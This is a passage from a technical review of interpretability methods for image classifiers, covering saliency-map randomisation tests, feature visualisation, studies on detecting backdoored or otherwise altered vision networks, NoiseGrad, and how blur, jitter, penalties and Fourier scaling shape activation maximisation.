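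Sriram and Conati also report that Adebayo referred them to a 2020 paper in which Sixt and colleagues say the original code for the two guided methods was flawed. Such a flaw could explain why the 2018 maps didn't change at all. It can't fully explain guided backpropagation's poor results, because Binder and colleagues also found the method much less sensitive than gradients in their own experiments. Its maps do seem to respond to the weights, but often only slightly on ordinary photographs.

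### Attempts to repair the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposed two modified tests, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) developed them further. Both leave aside the top-down order.

To reduce noise, Smooth MPRT averages each map over 50 slightly perturbed copies of the photograph before comparing maps. Consistent with the criticism, gradient maps then appeared much less sensitive to randomisation, while guided backpropagation's score hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise accounts for a small part of the differences between methods, or averaging 50 copies removes only a small part of the noise.

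Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. It sorts the saliency values of a map into bins and computes the entropy ξ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the values are spread evenly across the bins. The score is

(ξ(random model) − ξ(trained model)) / ξ(trained model)

A faithful map should become more disordered when the network's weights are randomised, so its score should be positive. A purely random map scores about zero because its entropy is about the same before and after randomisation. Hedström and colleagues tested ten saliency methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and none produced maps as disordered as a purely random one, even when the whole network was randomised.

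The new score also has a flaw, because its histogram ignores where the values are in the map. Shuffling a linear classifier's weights randomises the classifier but only reorders the values in its gradient map. The map's entropy therefore stays the same and the score is zero, even though the map describes the classifier exactly both before and after the shuffle.

### What a pass or a fail shows

Failing the test is strong evidence against a saliency map when the whole network has been randomised, the comparison keeps the signs, and the new map still closely matches the old one. Most of what the map shows must then come from the photograph and the architecture. This rules out using the map to find faults in what that network has learned, though the same method may do better on another task, as Yona and Greenfeld showed. High similarity is much weaker evidence when only the top layers have been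 randomised.

Passing the test shows only that randomising the weights changed the map, and the change may be mostly noise. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend the test as a yes-or-no check and advise against using it to rank methods that pass.

### Newer methods

Papers that introduce new saliency methods now often include the randomisation test and usually report a pass. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) introduced a method based on wavelets, which split an image into coarse and fine detail. Its maps for a ResNet-18 correlated less and less with the originals as the randomisation moved down the network. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports large changes in the maps of HiT, an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, although the similarity was higher when measured by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*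 (2025) applied the test from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. In the top-down and bottom-up versions, the maps lost their structure as soon as one layer had been randomised. These results rule out the worst case, a map that would look the same for any network, but they come from the methods' inventors and don't show that the new maps are better than older ones.

Results were less clear in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026), a comparison of older methods. Grad-CAM scored zero or nearly zero on the original test and both modified versions, for every network. The study counts low scores as good on all three, but it attributes Grad-CAM's scores to the noise problem and concludes that the metrics are unsuitable for this method. Low scores also mean different things on different tests. A score near zero on the original test means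 that the map changed completely, whereas an Efficient MPRT score of zero, as Hedström and colleagues define it, means that the map's complexity did not change at all.

The same study tested CRAFT, which explains a classifier through recurring visual concepts. For two of the three networks, ConvNeXt-t and ResNet50, CRAFT's explanations became less sensitive to randomisation as training made the network more accurate. One might expect the opposite, since a more accurate network has more learned structure for randomisation to destroy.

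## Do feature visualisations reveal changes to a model better than saliency maps do?

Researchers have not shown that feature visualisations generally reveal changes to a model better than saliency maps do. In the most direct comparison so far, feature visualisations revealed 17 of 24 altered networks and the best saliency methods revealed 15, but a saliency method did better under two other measures of image similarity. Both kinds of explanation showed the large changes and missed many of the small ones. Feature visualisations have a clearer advantage when nobody has an image that triggers the fault, because a saliency map needs such an image.

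### Weight randomisation on synthesised images

No published study seems to have compared feature visualisations and saliency maps on the weight randomisation test. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the test mainly for feature attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps.

A feature visualisation that starts from random noise should change drastically once all the weights are random. Guided backpropagation does badly on the test largely because its maps keep the outlines of the photograph, and a search that starts from noise uses no photograph. Every step of the search also follows a gradient computed with the network's current weights. The linear neuron's feature visualisation is a scaled copy of its weights, so new weights give an entirely new image.

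The order of randomisation needs more care than it does for saliency maps. A channel in the fifth layer depends only on the weights in layers one to five, so a cascade that starts at the top would correctly leave the channel's image unchanged until it reached the fifth layer. If the unit is a class output and only the top layer is random, the "dog" output becomes an arbitrary mixture of the trained features below it. Its image should no longer show a dog, but it may well still contain fur, wheels and leaves. Someone who measured overall similarity could mistake these remaining features for insensitivity to the randomisation. Binder and colleagues warn against much the same mistake for saliency maps.

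As with saliency maps, a change in the visualisation would be weak evidence on its own, because search without a regulariser often ends in static, which can differ between runs even when the weights are the same. A strong regulariser could hide a real change by giving every image the same general look. A fair test would compare trained and random networks, compare several random starts on the same network, and repeat both comparisons with the regulariser at different strengths.

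The nearest thing to such a test is in an appendix to *Feature Accentuation* (2024). The method of that name starts the search from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and looks for

argmax over x of [ a(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ]

where h(x) is the list of activations in an early layer. The regulariser keeps the new image close to the photograph in the way an early layer represents it. The appendix applies cascading randomisation to the photograph of a junco, a small bird, that Adebayo and colleagues had used in 2018, and pushes it towards each of four bird classes. With the trained network, the bird changed towards the chosen class. With some layers random, the image changed towards seemingly random targets. As more layers became random, the search stopped altering the photograph at all.

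This counts as a pass in a sense, since the chosen class disappeared. But the explanation of an almost entirely random network was then an unaltered photograph of a junco, which a viewer could easily mistake for the image of a good junco detector. This may have happened because λ was fixed at 0.1. *Feature Accentuation* reports elsewhere that the useful range of λ differs considerably between networks, so a value that suits the trained network may be far too strong for a randomised one. The appendix includes no similarity scores or saliency maps for comparison, so it doesn't show which kind of explanation is more sensitive to the weights.

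Random networks can also produce images with visible structure. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) used feature visualisations of a randomly initialised ResNet-50 as training data for other networks, and took them from units near the output because these gave more image-like results. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) synthesised textures with an untrained VGG network by searching for images whose activations matched those of a given picture. It argues that if an untrained network gives much the same visualisation as a trained one, the image is informative about the architecture and not about the training. This is less of a worry for activation maximisation, where no given picture supplies the texture, but it is still a good reason to run a randomised control before attributing a pattern in a feature visualisation to what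 the network has learned.

### Networks with altered behaviour

Someone who audits a classifier usually wants to notice changes that leave it working, whereas randomisation destroys the network. To test whether visualisations reveal such changes, Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, compared 24 altered ResNet-50 classifiers with 12 reference networks trained identically except for their random seeds. They checked whether an altered network's pictures differed from the reference pictures more than the reference pictures differed from one another.

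They tested four saliency methods (guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM) and one kind of feature visualisation, called a Caricature. For a photograph x and a layer whose activations are h(x), the Caricature is

argmax over x′ of h(x′)·h(x)

with the usual regularisers added. This is activation maximisation for a direction in the layer, but the photograph determines the direction. A Caricature therefore describes how a layer reacts to one photograph, which makes it partly a local explanation. Denain and Steinhardt leave visualisations that need no photograph to future work, so their results bear only indirectly on the ordinary image of a neuron or class.

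To score a picture z from an altered network against the pictures z₁, …, zₙ from the n = 12 reference networks, they divided one average distance by another:

A = [ (1/n) Σᵢ d(z, zᵢ) ] / [ (2/(n(n − 1))) Σᵢ<ⱼ d(zᵢ, zⱼ) ]

Here d is LPIPS, a distance computed from the activations that two pictures cause in a separate image classifier. It agrees well with people's judgements of similarity. If the altered network's picture is on average 0.6 away from the reference pictures, and these are on average 0.4 apart, the anomaly score A is 1.5. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the scores over 50 photographs and, for Caricatures, also over seven layers. They counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every reference network. With twelve reference networks, an ordinary network would be counted as detected by chance about once in 13 attempts, so a single detection is weak evidence.

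The table converts their detection rates into numbers of networks.

| Alteration | Networks | Caricatures | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs with added noise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained on restyled photographs, so that shape matters more than texture | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained to resist adversarial examples | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
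| Backdoor: a trigger in the image causes a wrong answer | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Trained with the class number printed on some or all photographs | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on photographs with blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained without one of the classes | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 17 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 13 |

Every method did well on the ten networks in the first three rows. Most of those networks are also noticeably less accurate on ordinary test photographs, so measuring their accuracy would be enough to show that they had changed. The other 14 networks are a better test, because most of them have nearly normal accuracy and fail only on particular inputs. Caricatures revealed seven of these, guided backpropagation six, integrated gradients five, and the two Grad-CAM methods four each.

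The small lead for Caricatures depends on the distance measure. LPIPS uses a classifier to compare pictures, which is AlexNet in the table. When Denain and Steinhardt used VGG instead, integrated gradients revealed 16 networks and Caricatures 15. With SqueezeNet, guided backpropagation revealed 18 and Caricatures 16. The choice of layer matters even more. With AlexNet as the classifier, Caricatures of a single layer revealed between 10 and 17 networks. The methods generally found obvious changes and missed subtle ones under all three measures, as Denain and Steinhardt say, but the ranking of the methods varied.

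Guided backpropagation's strong result is surprising, because its maps change so little when the weights become random. One possible reason is that the anomaly score divides by the variation between ordinary networks, whereas the 2018 randomisation test compared maps directly. If a method's maps hardly vary between ordinary networks, even a faint change will stand out, so a good detection score does not guarantee a change that a person could see, let alone interpret.

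The complete failure on missing classes may be due more to the networks than to the pictures. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing a class has only a minor effect on the learned features, because classes share most of them. One of these networks was trained without images of Welsh springer spaniels and got every photograph of one wrong, but it had learned features for fur and ears from other dogs. A Caricature of its middle layers could look normal and still be accurate. But it would be useless for an audit, because the fault lies in how the network combines its features.

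Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score is highest on the photographs where the network misbehaves. For each of 14 altered networks, they scored 40 normal and 40 abnormal photographs and computed the probability that a random abnormal photograph scores higher than a random normal one. Chance is 0.5, and values from 0.4 to 0.6 are indistinguishable from chance.

Saliency maps were clearly better at revealing backdoors, with probabilities of 0.94 or more for every method and every backdoor. Caricatures scored 0.69 to 0.93 at the deepest layer and 0.37 to 0.80 at the other six. Saliency maps also did better on blurred faces (0.76 to 0.87), where caricatures of only one of the seven layers did comparably well. Most results for missing classes were close to chance. For the printed class numbers, integrated gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85 when up to half of the training photographs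 carried a number, but only 0.42 when all of them did, which Denain and Steinhardt found surprising.

They suggest that saliency maps do well on backdoors because the maps are designed to highlight specific regions, and a trigger occupies one. But results were worse for a number printed in the corner of a photograph, which also occupies a specific region. Caricatures may do worse on backdoors because they summarise a whole layer's reaction, and a small trigger can make little difference to that reaction until the last layers.

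Denain and Steinhardt meant these tests to be easy. Real networks differ in architecture and training settings as well as random seed, so the ordinary variation between them would be much larger than in the tests, and an auditor may have no reference networks at all. They therefore treat failing a test as strong evidence that a method isn't sensitive enough, and passing as only weak evidence that it is. By that standard, neither Caricatures nor any of the saliency methods is reliable for finding subtle faults.

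### Finding planted faults

A high anomaly score shows that something has changed, but not what. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether explanations help people identify the change. They planted 12 faults, called trojans, in their main network, a ResNet-50. Each fault links a trigger to a wrong class. Four triggers are small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that makes the network classify the image as a bullfrog. Another four are styles, such as wood grain, that affect the whole image. The last four are everyday objects, such as a fork, which may make the network classify a photograph as a cicada. Because the researchers know the triggers, they can check whether an explanation is right.

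They first tested 16 saliency methods on images containing pasted triggers only. They scored each method by the pixel-by-pixel correlation between its saliency map and a mask with the value 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and scored a simple edge detector for comparison. Over 100 images on each of two networks, most methods struggled to beat the edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers up regions of the image in turn and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. Plain gradients and four other methods beat it on average, but only modestly.

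This score is somewhat harsh because it measures how well a map outlines the trigger, which may differ from how well the map reflects what the network uses. Suppose that the trigger covers 8% of the image and the network relies on only a quarter of the trigger, say the eyes of the smiley face. A map that marks exactly this quarter describes what the network uses perfectly, but its correlation with the mask is only about 0.48. Even so, a useful map should score well above an edge detector, which marks edges all over the photograph.

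The results seem to conflict with the near-perfect scores for backdoors that Denain and Steinhardt report. Denain and Steinhardt describe the newer results as showing that most methods could roughly locate the trigger but failed to beat a simple baseline. The difference probably arises because they compared each map with maps of the same image from normal networks, while Casper and colleagues looked at one map at a time. Comparing maps largely cancels out the outlines that appear in all of them and leaves the trigger. A saliency map may therefore be much more informative to an auditor who also has an unaltered network.

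Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that synthesise or select images without access to any image containing the trigger. Seven came from earlier work and two were new. Four of the seven are feature visualisations in the ordinary sense. They differ in two respects:

- The unit is either the output for the wrong class or one of ten neurons in the layer below that strongly raise that output.
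- The image is either a sum of waves of different frequencies (a Fourier parameterisation) or the output of a small pattern-producing network (CPPN), whose weights the search adjusts instead of the pixels.

The remaining methods mostly search for patches that push a network towards the wrong class when pasted into photographs. SNAFUE, one of the two new methods, looks for natural images that have this effect.

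For each method and fault, the researchers generated 100 images and kept the ten that best satisfied the method's own objective. They then asked people to pick the true trigger from eight options after seeing these images. A separate group of 100 people tested each of the nine methods, and another 100 saw the images from all nine at once. Guessing would give 12.5% correct answers. No single method brought people above 50% on average, and none worked for the style triggers.

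The most important result here is how differently the feature visualisations ranked. Images of the class output from the pattern-producing network were among the best of the nine methods, along with SNAFUE and two kinds of patch made with an image generator. Images with a Fourier parameterisation were among the worst and gave no compelling sign of success. Both kinds of image visualised the same class output of the same faulty network, so the difference must come largely from how the search represented the image. Whether a feature visualisation reveals a fault can therefore depend heavily on the regulariser, and a comparison of "global" with "local" explanations that uses only one regulariser could favour either, depending on which regulariser it uses.

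Visualising neurons in the layer below worked less well than visualising the class output. Casper and colleagues think that several neurons together usually carry a feature such as a trigger, and that images of single neurons add a lot of distracting material. This casts some doubt on the common practice of explaining a network neuron by neuron, but the evidence is limited because it covers only 12 faults, with ten neurons per fault.

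Casper and colleagues conclude that synthesis methods "do more with less", since they need no image that contains the trigger. That fairly describes what the methods require, but the scores can't be used to rank the two families, because one is a correlation with a mask and the other is a share of correct answers. Each family also had a different kind of help. The saliency methods received images containing the trigger, and the people who judged the synthesised images chose from eight options that included the right answer. It would be hard to give both families the same task, because people shown a saliency map over a photograph with a smiley face stuck on it would notice the smiley face whatever the map marked.

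None of the surveys included images from an unaltered network, so the answers show how well people can identify a trigger from an image, but not how much the image changed when the network acquired the fault. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted faults very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find. They also caution that the results may be sensitive to survey design.

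*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that entrants set a new record on this benchmark, but that it is still difficult to help people diagnose such faults reliably.

### Small changes to the weights

An explanation should respond to changes that matter, but it should not depend on exact weights that hardly affect the network's behaviour. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, use this idea to improve explanations. They make M slightly noisy copies of a network and average over them. If Ŵ stands for the trained weights, the weights of copy i are

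Wᵢ = Ŵ·ηᵢ

where each entry of ηᵢ is a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. For a saliency method E and an input x, the averaged map is

E_NG(x) = (1/M) Σᵢ E(x, f(·, Wᵢ))

Bykov and colleagues found that ten copies are usually enough, and they recommend increasing σ until the classifier has lost about 5% of its accuracy above chance. For example, chance accuracy is 10% with ten equally common classes, so a classifier with 92% accuracy is 82 points above chance. Losing 5% of those points would lower its accuracy to about 88%.

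The method does not help with a linear neuron, because averaging the noisy weights roughly recovers the original ones. With σ = 0.2 and ten copies, each averaged weight is off by about 6%, so the averaged map is slightly worse than the plain one. Any benefit must come from deeper networks, where a small change in the weights can alter which neurons are active and so change the gradient abruptly. Averaging should then cancel effects that are specific to one exact set of weights.

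Bykov and colleagues measured the benefit of adding noise on 256 images of handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs. Because the background carried no information about the digit, they could treat the area around the digit as the area a saliency map should highlight. They compared plain gradients with SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, which adds noise to both the image and the weights.

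| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | NoiseGrad | FusionGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation: share of the most salient pixels that fall around the digit (higher is better) | 0.732 | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.844 |
| Faithfulness: correlation between the saliency of blacked-out pixels and the change in output (higher is better) | 0.341 | 0.347 | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| Robustness: largest change in the map after a slight change to the image (lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.059 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
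| Sparseness: concentration of the saliency in few pixels (higher is better) | 0.627 | 0.531 | 0.579 | 0.572 |

NoiseGrad most clearly improved robustness, where the score got better by about 70%. Faithfulness, measured by a form of the deletion test, improved by only 0.022, while the standard deviation across images was about 0.15. So averaging over weights makes saliency maps much steadier and better focused on the digit, but only slightly better at predicting what the network will do. Bykov and colleagues also ran the weight randomisation test. They report only that the maps were not completely uninformative about the trained weights, and that maps of trained and random networks were slightly more correlated for NoiseGrad than for SmoothGrad. The steadier maps were therefore, if anything, a little less sensitive to what the network had learned.

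SmoothGrad needs an input to which it can add noise, whereas NoiseGrad alters only the network. Bykov and colleagues could therefore apply it to activation maximisation as well, by searching for

argmax over x in C of (1/M) Σᵢ a(x, Wᵢ)

where C is the set of images that the regulariser allows and a(x, Wᵢ) is the unit's activation in copy i. The image must now activate the unit in most of the noisy copies, not only in the trained network. Suppose that a pattern of fine stripes gives an activation of 8 in the trained network but an average of 3 in the copies, while a dog's face gives 6 and 5.5. A search that found the highest peak would produce stripes for the trained network and the face for the average. If the stripes work only because of a delicate balance between particular weights, the face is probably the better guide to what the unit does on photographs. It is not the image that activates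 the actual network most, so the weight noise acts as another regulariser.

The evidence that this helps is purely visual. Bykov and colleagues synthesised images for several class outputs of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, with and without NoiseGrad, and judged the NoiseGrad versions more vivid and easier to understand. They reported nothing comparable to the four measures in the table for these images, and vividness is a matter of plausibility rather than faithfulness. One could synthesise a separate image for each noisy copy of the network and compare the differences between copies with the differences between random starts on one copy. If the images varied much more between copies, even though the unit responded to photographs in almost the same way, the visualisation would reflect details of the weights that have little to do with the unit's normal behaviour.

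## What do blur, cropping, jitter and frequency priors do to the optimisation?

Regularisers act on the search in four ways. Penalties and random transformations change the objective, so a different image scores highest. Blur and pixel clipping alter the image between steps. Hard constraints rule out some images. Fourier scaling and similar reparameterisations do not change which image scores highest, but they change the path of the search and often the image it reaches. All four tend to make the image depend less on the network and more on the researcher's idea of what an image should look like. This can be an advantage if the aim is to learn how a unit responds to ordinary photographs.

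### Penalties

The L2 penalty that Simonyan and colleagues used, R(x) = Σx², keeps a few extreme pixel values from dominating the image. Pixel values are differences from the training average, so zero is a neutral colour. For a linear neuron, the penalty only sets the image's contrast, so it does little by itself to remove static.

Yosinski and colleagues, in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, replaced the penalty with an operation r on the image:

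x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

In this scheme L2 decay is r(x) = (1 − θ)x, which shrinks every pixel by the same fraction after each step, and the search fails if the decay is too strong. If the gradient is a constant g, the image stops growing at ((1 − θ)/θ)·ηg, which has the same direction as the solution with an L2 penalty. This limit is about 2.3 gradient steps for θ = 0.3 and nearly 10,000 for θ = 0.0001. Yosinski and colleagues use both values in their recommended settings.

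In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) use a steeper penalty, which raises the length of each pixel's colour vector to the sixth power. A pixel at twice the typical length is penalised 64 times as much as a typical one. Without some such limit, the search could raise the contrast indefinitely in many networks, as it could for the linear neuron. They also cap each pixel at twice the typical length, but found that this cap was not enough on its own, because pixels tended to pile up at it.

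Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring pixels instead of the pixel values themselves. Mahendran and Vedaldi had introduced it in an earlier paper on reconstructing photographs from activations. Leaving out constants, their version is

R(x) = Σ [ (xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² ]^(β/2)

where the sum covers all pixels and colours. The exponent β determines what happens to edges. Suppose that the brightness has to rise by 1 over ten pixels. With β = 1, a single sharp jump costs 1, and so do ten small rises of 0.1. With β = 2, the jump still costs 1, but the ten small rises cost only 0.1 in total, so the search will replace sharp edges with gradual ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left isolated spikes in their reconstructions, and that 1.5 and 2 removed the spikes but blurred the image. They settled on 2. At that value the penalty is also a frequency prior: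 if one makes a pattern of stripes twice as fine without changing its contrast, it costs about four times as much.

### Random transformations

Jitter, rotation and resizing change the objective too. The search no longer maximises the activation for the image itself, but the average activation over slightly altered copies:

argmax over x of E[ a(τ(x)) ] − λR(x)

Here τ is a random shift, rotation or change of size, and E is the average over these changes. Each step approximates the average by applying one random τ to the image and following the gradient for the changed image. Over hundreds of steps, this has much the same effect as using the exact average. Google researchers introduced jitter, the random shift, in 2015.

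Jitter suppresses patterns whose effect on a unit depends on their exact position. Fine patterns often depend on position in this way, but jitter does not suppress fine detail as such. Suppose a unit's weights along a row of pixels alternate between +1 and −1. The unit responds strongly to matching stripes, but a shift of one pixel swaps the bright and dark stripes and makes the response equally negative. If shifts of zero and one pixel are equally likely, the average response is zero and the search gains nothing from stripes. If the unit is instead a channel that responds to stripes wherever they are, a shift makes almost no difference and the stripes survive. Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025), in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, similarly write that such transformations penalise high frequencies "unless they are robust to being moved around".

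Jitter can even make an image sharper. Random shifts move the image relative to the checkerboard patterns in the gradient, so the patterns partly average out. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter produced larger and crisper structures in images for the "tree frog" output of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier.

The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. A 5-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels but does not move the centre. Rotation and resizing therefore mainly affect the outer parts of the image, while jitter shifts every part equally. If a unit depends on exact position or angle, a visualisation made with these transformations will understate that dependence.

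### Blur and pixel clipping

One can describe any image as a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Gaussian blur multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor b, which is close to 1 for coarse waves and close to 0 for very fine ones. Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image every few steps, and this repetition makes the effect much stronger than that of a single blur. If the gradient for a wave is a constant g and blurring follows every step, the wave's strength settles at

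(b/(1 − b))·ηg

If each step adds the same gradient to every wave in the image and blurring then multiplies a wave's amplitude by b, the amplitude levels off at b/(1 − b) gradient steps. That is 99 steps for a coarse wave with b = 0.99 and one step for a fine wave with b = 0.5. A single blur would roughly halve the fine wave relative to the coarse one, but blurring at every step reduces it 99-fold.

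Olah and colleagues describe blurring as equivalent to an L2 penalty that depends on frequency. Its main drawback, they note, is that it removes real edges along with the static, since both contain high frequencies. A bilateral filter, which averages mainly neighbouring pixels of similar colour, preserves edges somewhat better.

"Cropping" can mean two quite different things in this literature. In the ordinary sense, it trims the border that researchers add to leave room for shifts and rotations, or picks a random window of the image as a form of jitter. The other operation, which Yosinski and colleagues call clipping, sets individual pixels to zero wherever they are in the image. (It is also different from clipping pixel values to a permitted range.) They introduced it because the gradient is rarely exactly zero, so even pixels that barely matter to the unit gradually fill with some pattern.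 They wanted to show only the main object, and used two rules for choosing which pixels to remove:

- Small norm: remove a pixel if the length of its colour vector is below a chosen percentile for the image.
- Small contribution: remove a pixel if |Σ x·∂a/∂x|, summed over its three colours, is below a chosen percentile.

The second rule applies gradient × input, a saliency method that Adebayo and colleagues tested, to the unfinished visualisation and takes the absolute value. This approximates how much the activation would change if a pixel were set to zero. Measuring the change exactly would take a separate pass through the network for each of the 51,529 pixels.

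Clipping can hide evidence that is spread thinly over the image. Suppose 10% of the pixels each add 5 units to the activation, and the other 90% each add 1. Removing the weaker 90%, as one of the recommended settings does, leaves a clear object on a plain background but removes 64% of the activation. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, clipping might remove the water. Clipping probably also favours whatever appears first, because a pixel at zero has only one gradient step to get back above the threshold. Clipping need not correspond to any penalty R, so there may be no objective that the finished image maximises.

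Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations of decay, blur and clipping, then chose four combinations by eye. For the "gorilla" output, one combination tended to show coarse patterns, another fine ones, and a third a sparse set of important regions. The unit and the network were the same each time, so the regularisers caused these differences in style. The combination they thought best used slight decay and blur and no clipping. Choosing by eye meant selecting for plausibility, and a different network might have led them to different settings.

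### Hard constraints

With a penalty, a pattern can still appear if it raises the activation enough to outweigh the penalty. A hard constraint excludes some images however strongly they would activate the network. Erhan and colleagues fix the image norm, and Bladon and Bent use a coarse image grid, which cannot represent fine detail. Cowsik and colleagues pass the image through a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1, so no pixel can leave the valid range. MACO is a much tighter constraint. It fixes the strength of every wave at its natural level, so the search can change only how the waves line up. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used MACO to make images that leave a classifier's second-to-last layer at zero.

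### Fourier scaling

In a Fourier parameterisation, the search adjusts the strengths of waves instead of the values of pixels. It adjusts a number zₖ for each wave k, and the strength of that wave in the image is sₖzₖ. The scale sₖ is large for coarse waves and small for fine ones. Cowsik and colleagues set sₖ to one divided by the frequency, so the coarsest waves in their 224-pixel images have a scale of 224 and the finest a scale of about 2. Like Olah and colleagues, they also transform the colours, because the red, green and blue values in photographs rise and fall together.

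The scaling slows the growth of fine waves but doesn't rule any out, since the search can still produce any fine wave by making its zₖ large enough. In plain gradient ascent, sₖ slows them twice, because it multiplies both the gradient that reaches zₖ and the resulting change in zₖ when that is converted into the image. A wave with a tenth of the scale therefore grows a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient.

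The scaling is essential, but some descriptions of the method leave it out. Zhu and Cangelosi write that optimising in the Fourier domain inherently suppresses high-frequency artefacts, but their printed algorithm has no scale factors. Without them, plain gradient ascent on the waves produces the same images as gradient ascent on the pixels, apart from a constant change in the step size. If their program follows the printed algorithm, any cleaner images must come from the random shifts, rotations and changes of size that the algorithm also applies.

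Olah and colleagues were unsure whether to call the scaling a regulariser. It does not move the peaks of the activation, but it can change which peak the search climbs. Their searches kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that the scaling only speeds up an unfinished search. But with all other regularisers switched off, the scaling still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. A small example shows how both observations can be true.

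### A unit with two frequencies

Suppose that an image consists of only two numbers, x₁ for coarse structure and x₂ for fine detail, and that a unit computes

a = x₁ + 3x₂

The larger weight on fine detail has some basis in real networks. Yosinski and colleagues report that, in the first layer of a classifier, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90 on photographs, against 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones. They tentatively suggest that later layers may give high-frequency filters larger weights to compensate, which would also enlarge the high-frequency part of the gradient.

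If every image must have length 1, the image with the highest activation is (1, 3)/√10, with an activation of 3.16. A low-pass filter that removes all fine detail leaves (1, 0), which has an activation of 1. Scaling the fine coordinate by 0.1 gives a first step along (1, 0.03), and the image of length 1 in that direction has an activation of 1.09.

The second model is a = x₁ − 3x₂, so fine detail lowers the activation instead of raising it. The table compares the two models' images by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The longer searches start from zero and replace the fixed length with an L2 penalty. Each step moves x₁ a tenth of the remaining distance to its final value, but because of the scaling, it moves x₂ only a thousandth of its remaining distance. The table shows the resulting images rescaled to length 1.

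| Search | Image for the first model | Activation | Similarity to the image for the changed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frequency prior | (0.32, 0.95) | 3.16 | −0.8 |
| Low-pass filter | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Scaling, after 1 step | (1.00, 0.03) | 1.09 | 0.998 |
| Scaling, after 100 steps | (0.96, 0.27) | 1.79 | 0.85 |
| Scaling, after 1,000 steps | (0.47, 0.88) | 3.12 | −0.57 |
| Scaling, without a limit | (0.32, 0.95) | 3.16 | −0.8 |

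The low-pass filter hides the change completely, however long the search runs. With scaling, the change is almost invisible at first but obvious after 1,000 steps. Scaling therefore acts as a regulariser only if the search stops early. Otherwise it just changes the path the search takes, so the number of steps also affects faithfulness.

Whether hiding the change is a mistake depends on the images of interest. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ vary independently across natural images, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The variance of the activation is then 1² + (3 × 0.1)² = 1.09, and x₁ causes 1/1.09, or 92%, of it. The filtered image therefore shows what causes most of the variation in activation on natural images. The unregularised image consists mostly of fine detail, which causes only 8% of the variance, so it could easily mislead a viewer about how the unit responds to photographs. If the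 variation follows a normal distribution, the average of all natural images that produce a particular high activation lies along (1, 0.03), the same direction as the first scaled step.

The filtered images do badly on the model-change test because they are identical for two different models. They do well on the prediction test because x₁ alone accounts for 92% of the variance in either model. But they exaggerate how alike the models are, since the two models' activations on natural images have a correlation of only 0.83. The 92% also holds only while fine detail stays as weak as it is in natural images. Adding a fine pattern of size 1 to a photograph can move the activation by 3 in either model, and an auditor worried about such tampering needs to know in which direction.

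A real unit may have several peaks, in which case a longer search may not reveal what the scaling has hidden. The scaling also makes the random starting image coarser. With the invented feather detector that also responds to very strong stripes, the search could therefore start with stripes too weak to affect the unit and settle on feathers. More steps would not help, because such weak stripes contribute nothing to the gradient. The search would miss the highest peak, but the feather image would be the better guide to how the unit behaves on photographs.

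### Why a strong prior hides the model

There is a general reason why strong regularisation makes images less dependent on the model. Let x₀ be the image with the lowest penalty R, and let M be the largest difference in activation between any two allowed images. Because x∗ does at least as well as x₀ on the objective a(x) − λR(x),

R(x∗) − R(x₀) ≤ M/λ

As λ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so x∗ tends to the image that minimises R. Because R does not depend on the network, this image is the same for every model. With an L2 penalty, it is a uniform field of the average colour. Total variation is zero for any uniform field, so the network can affect at most the colour.

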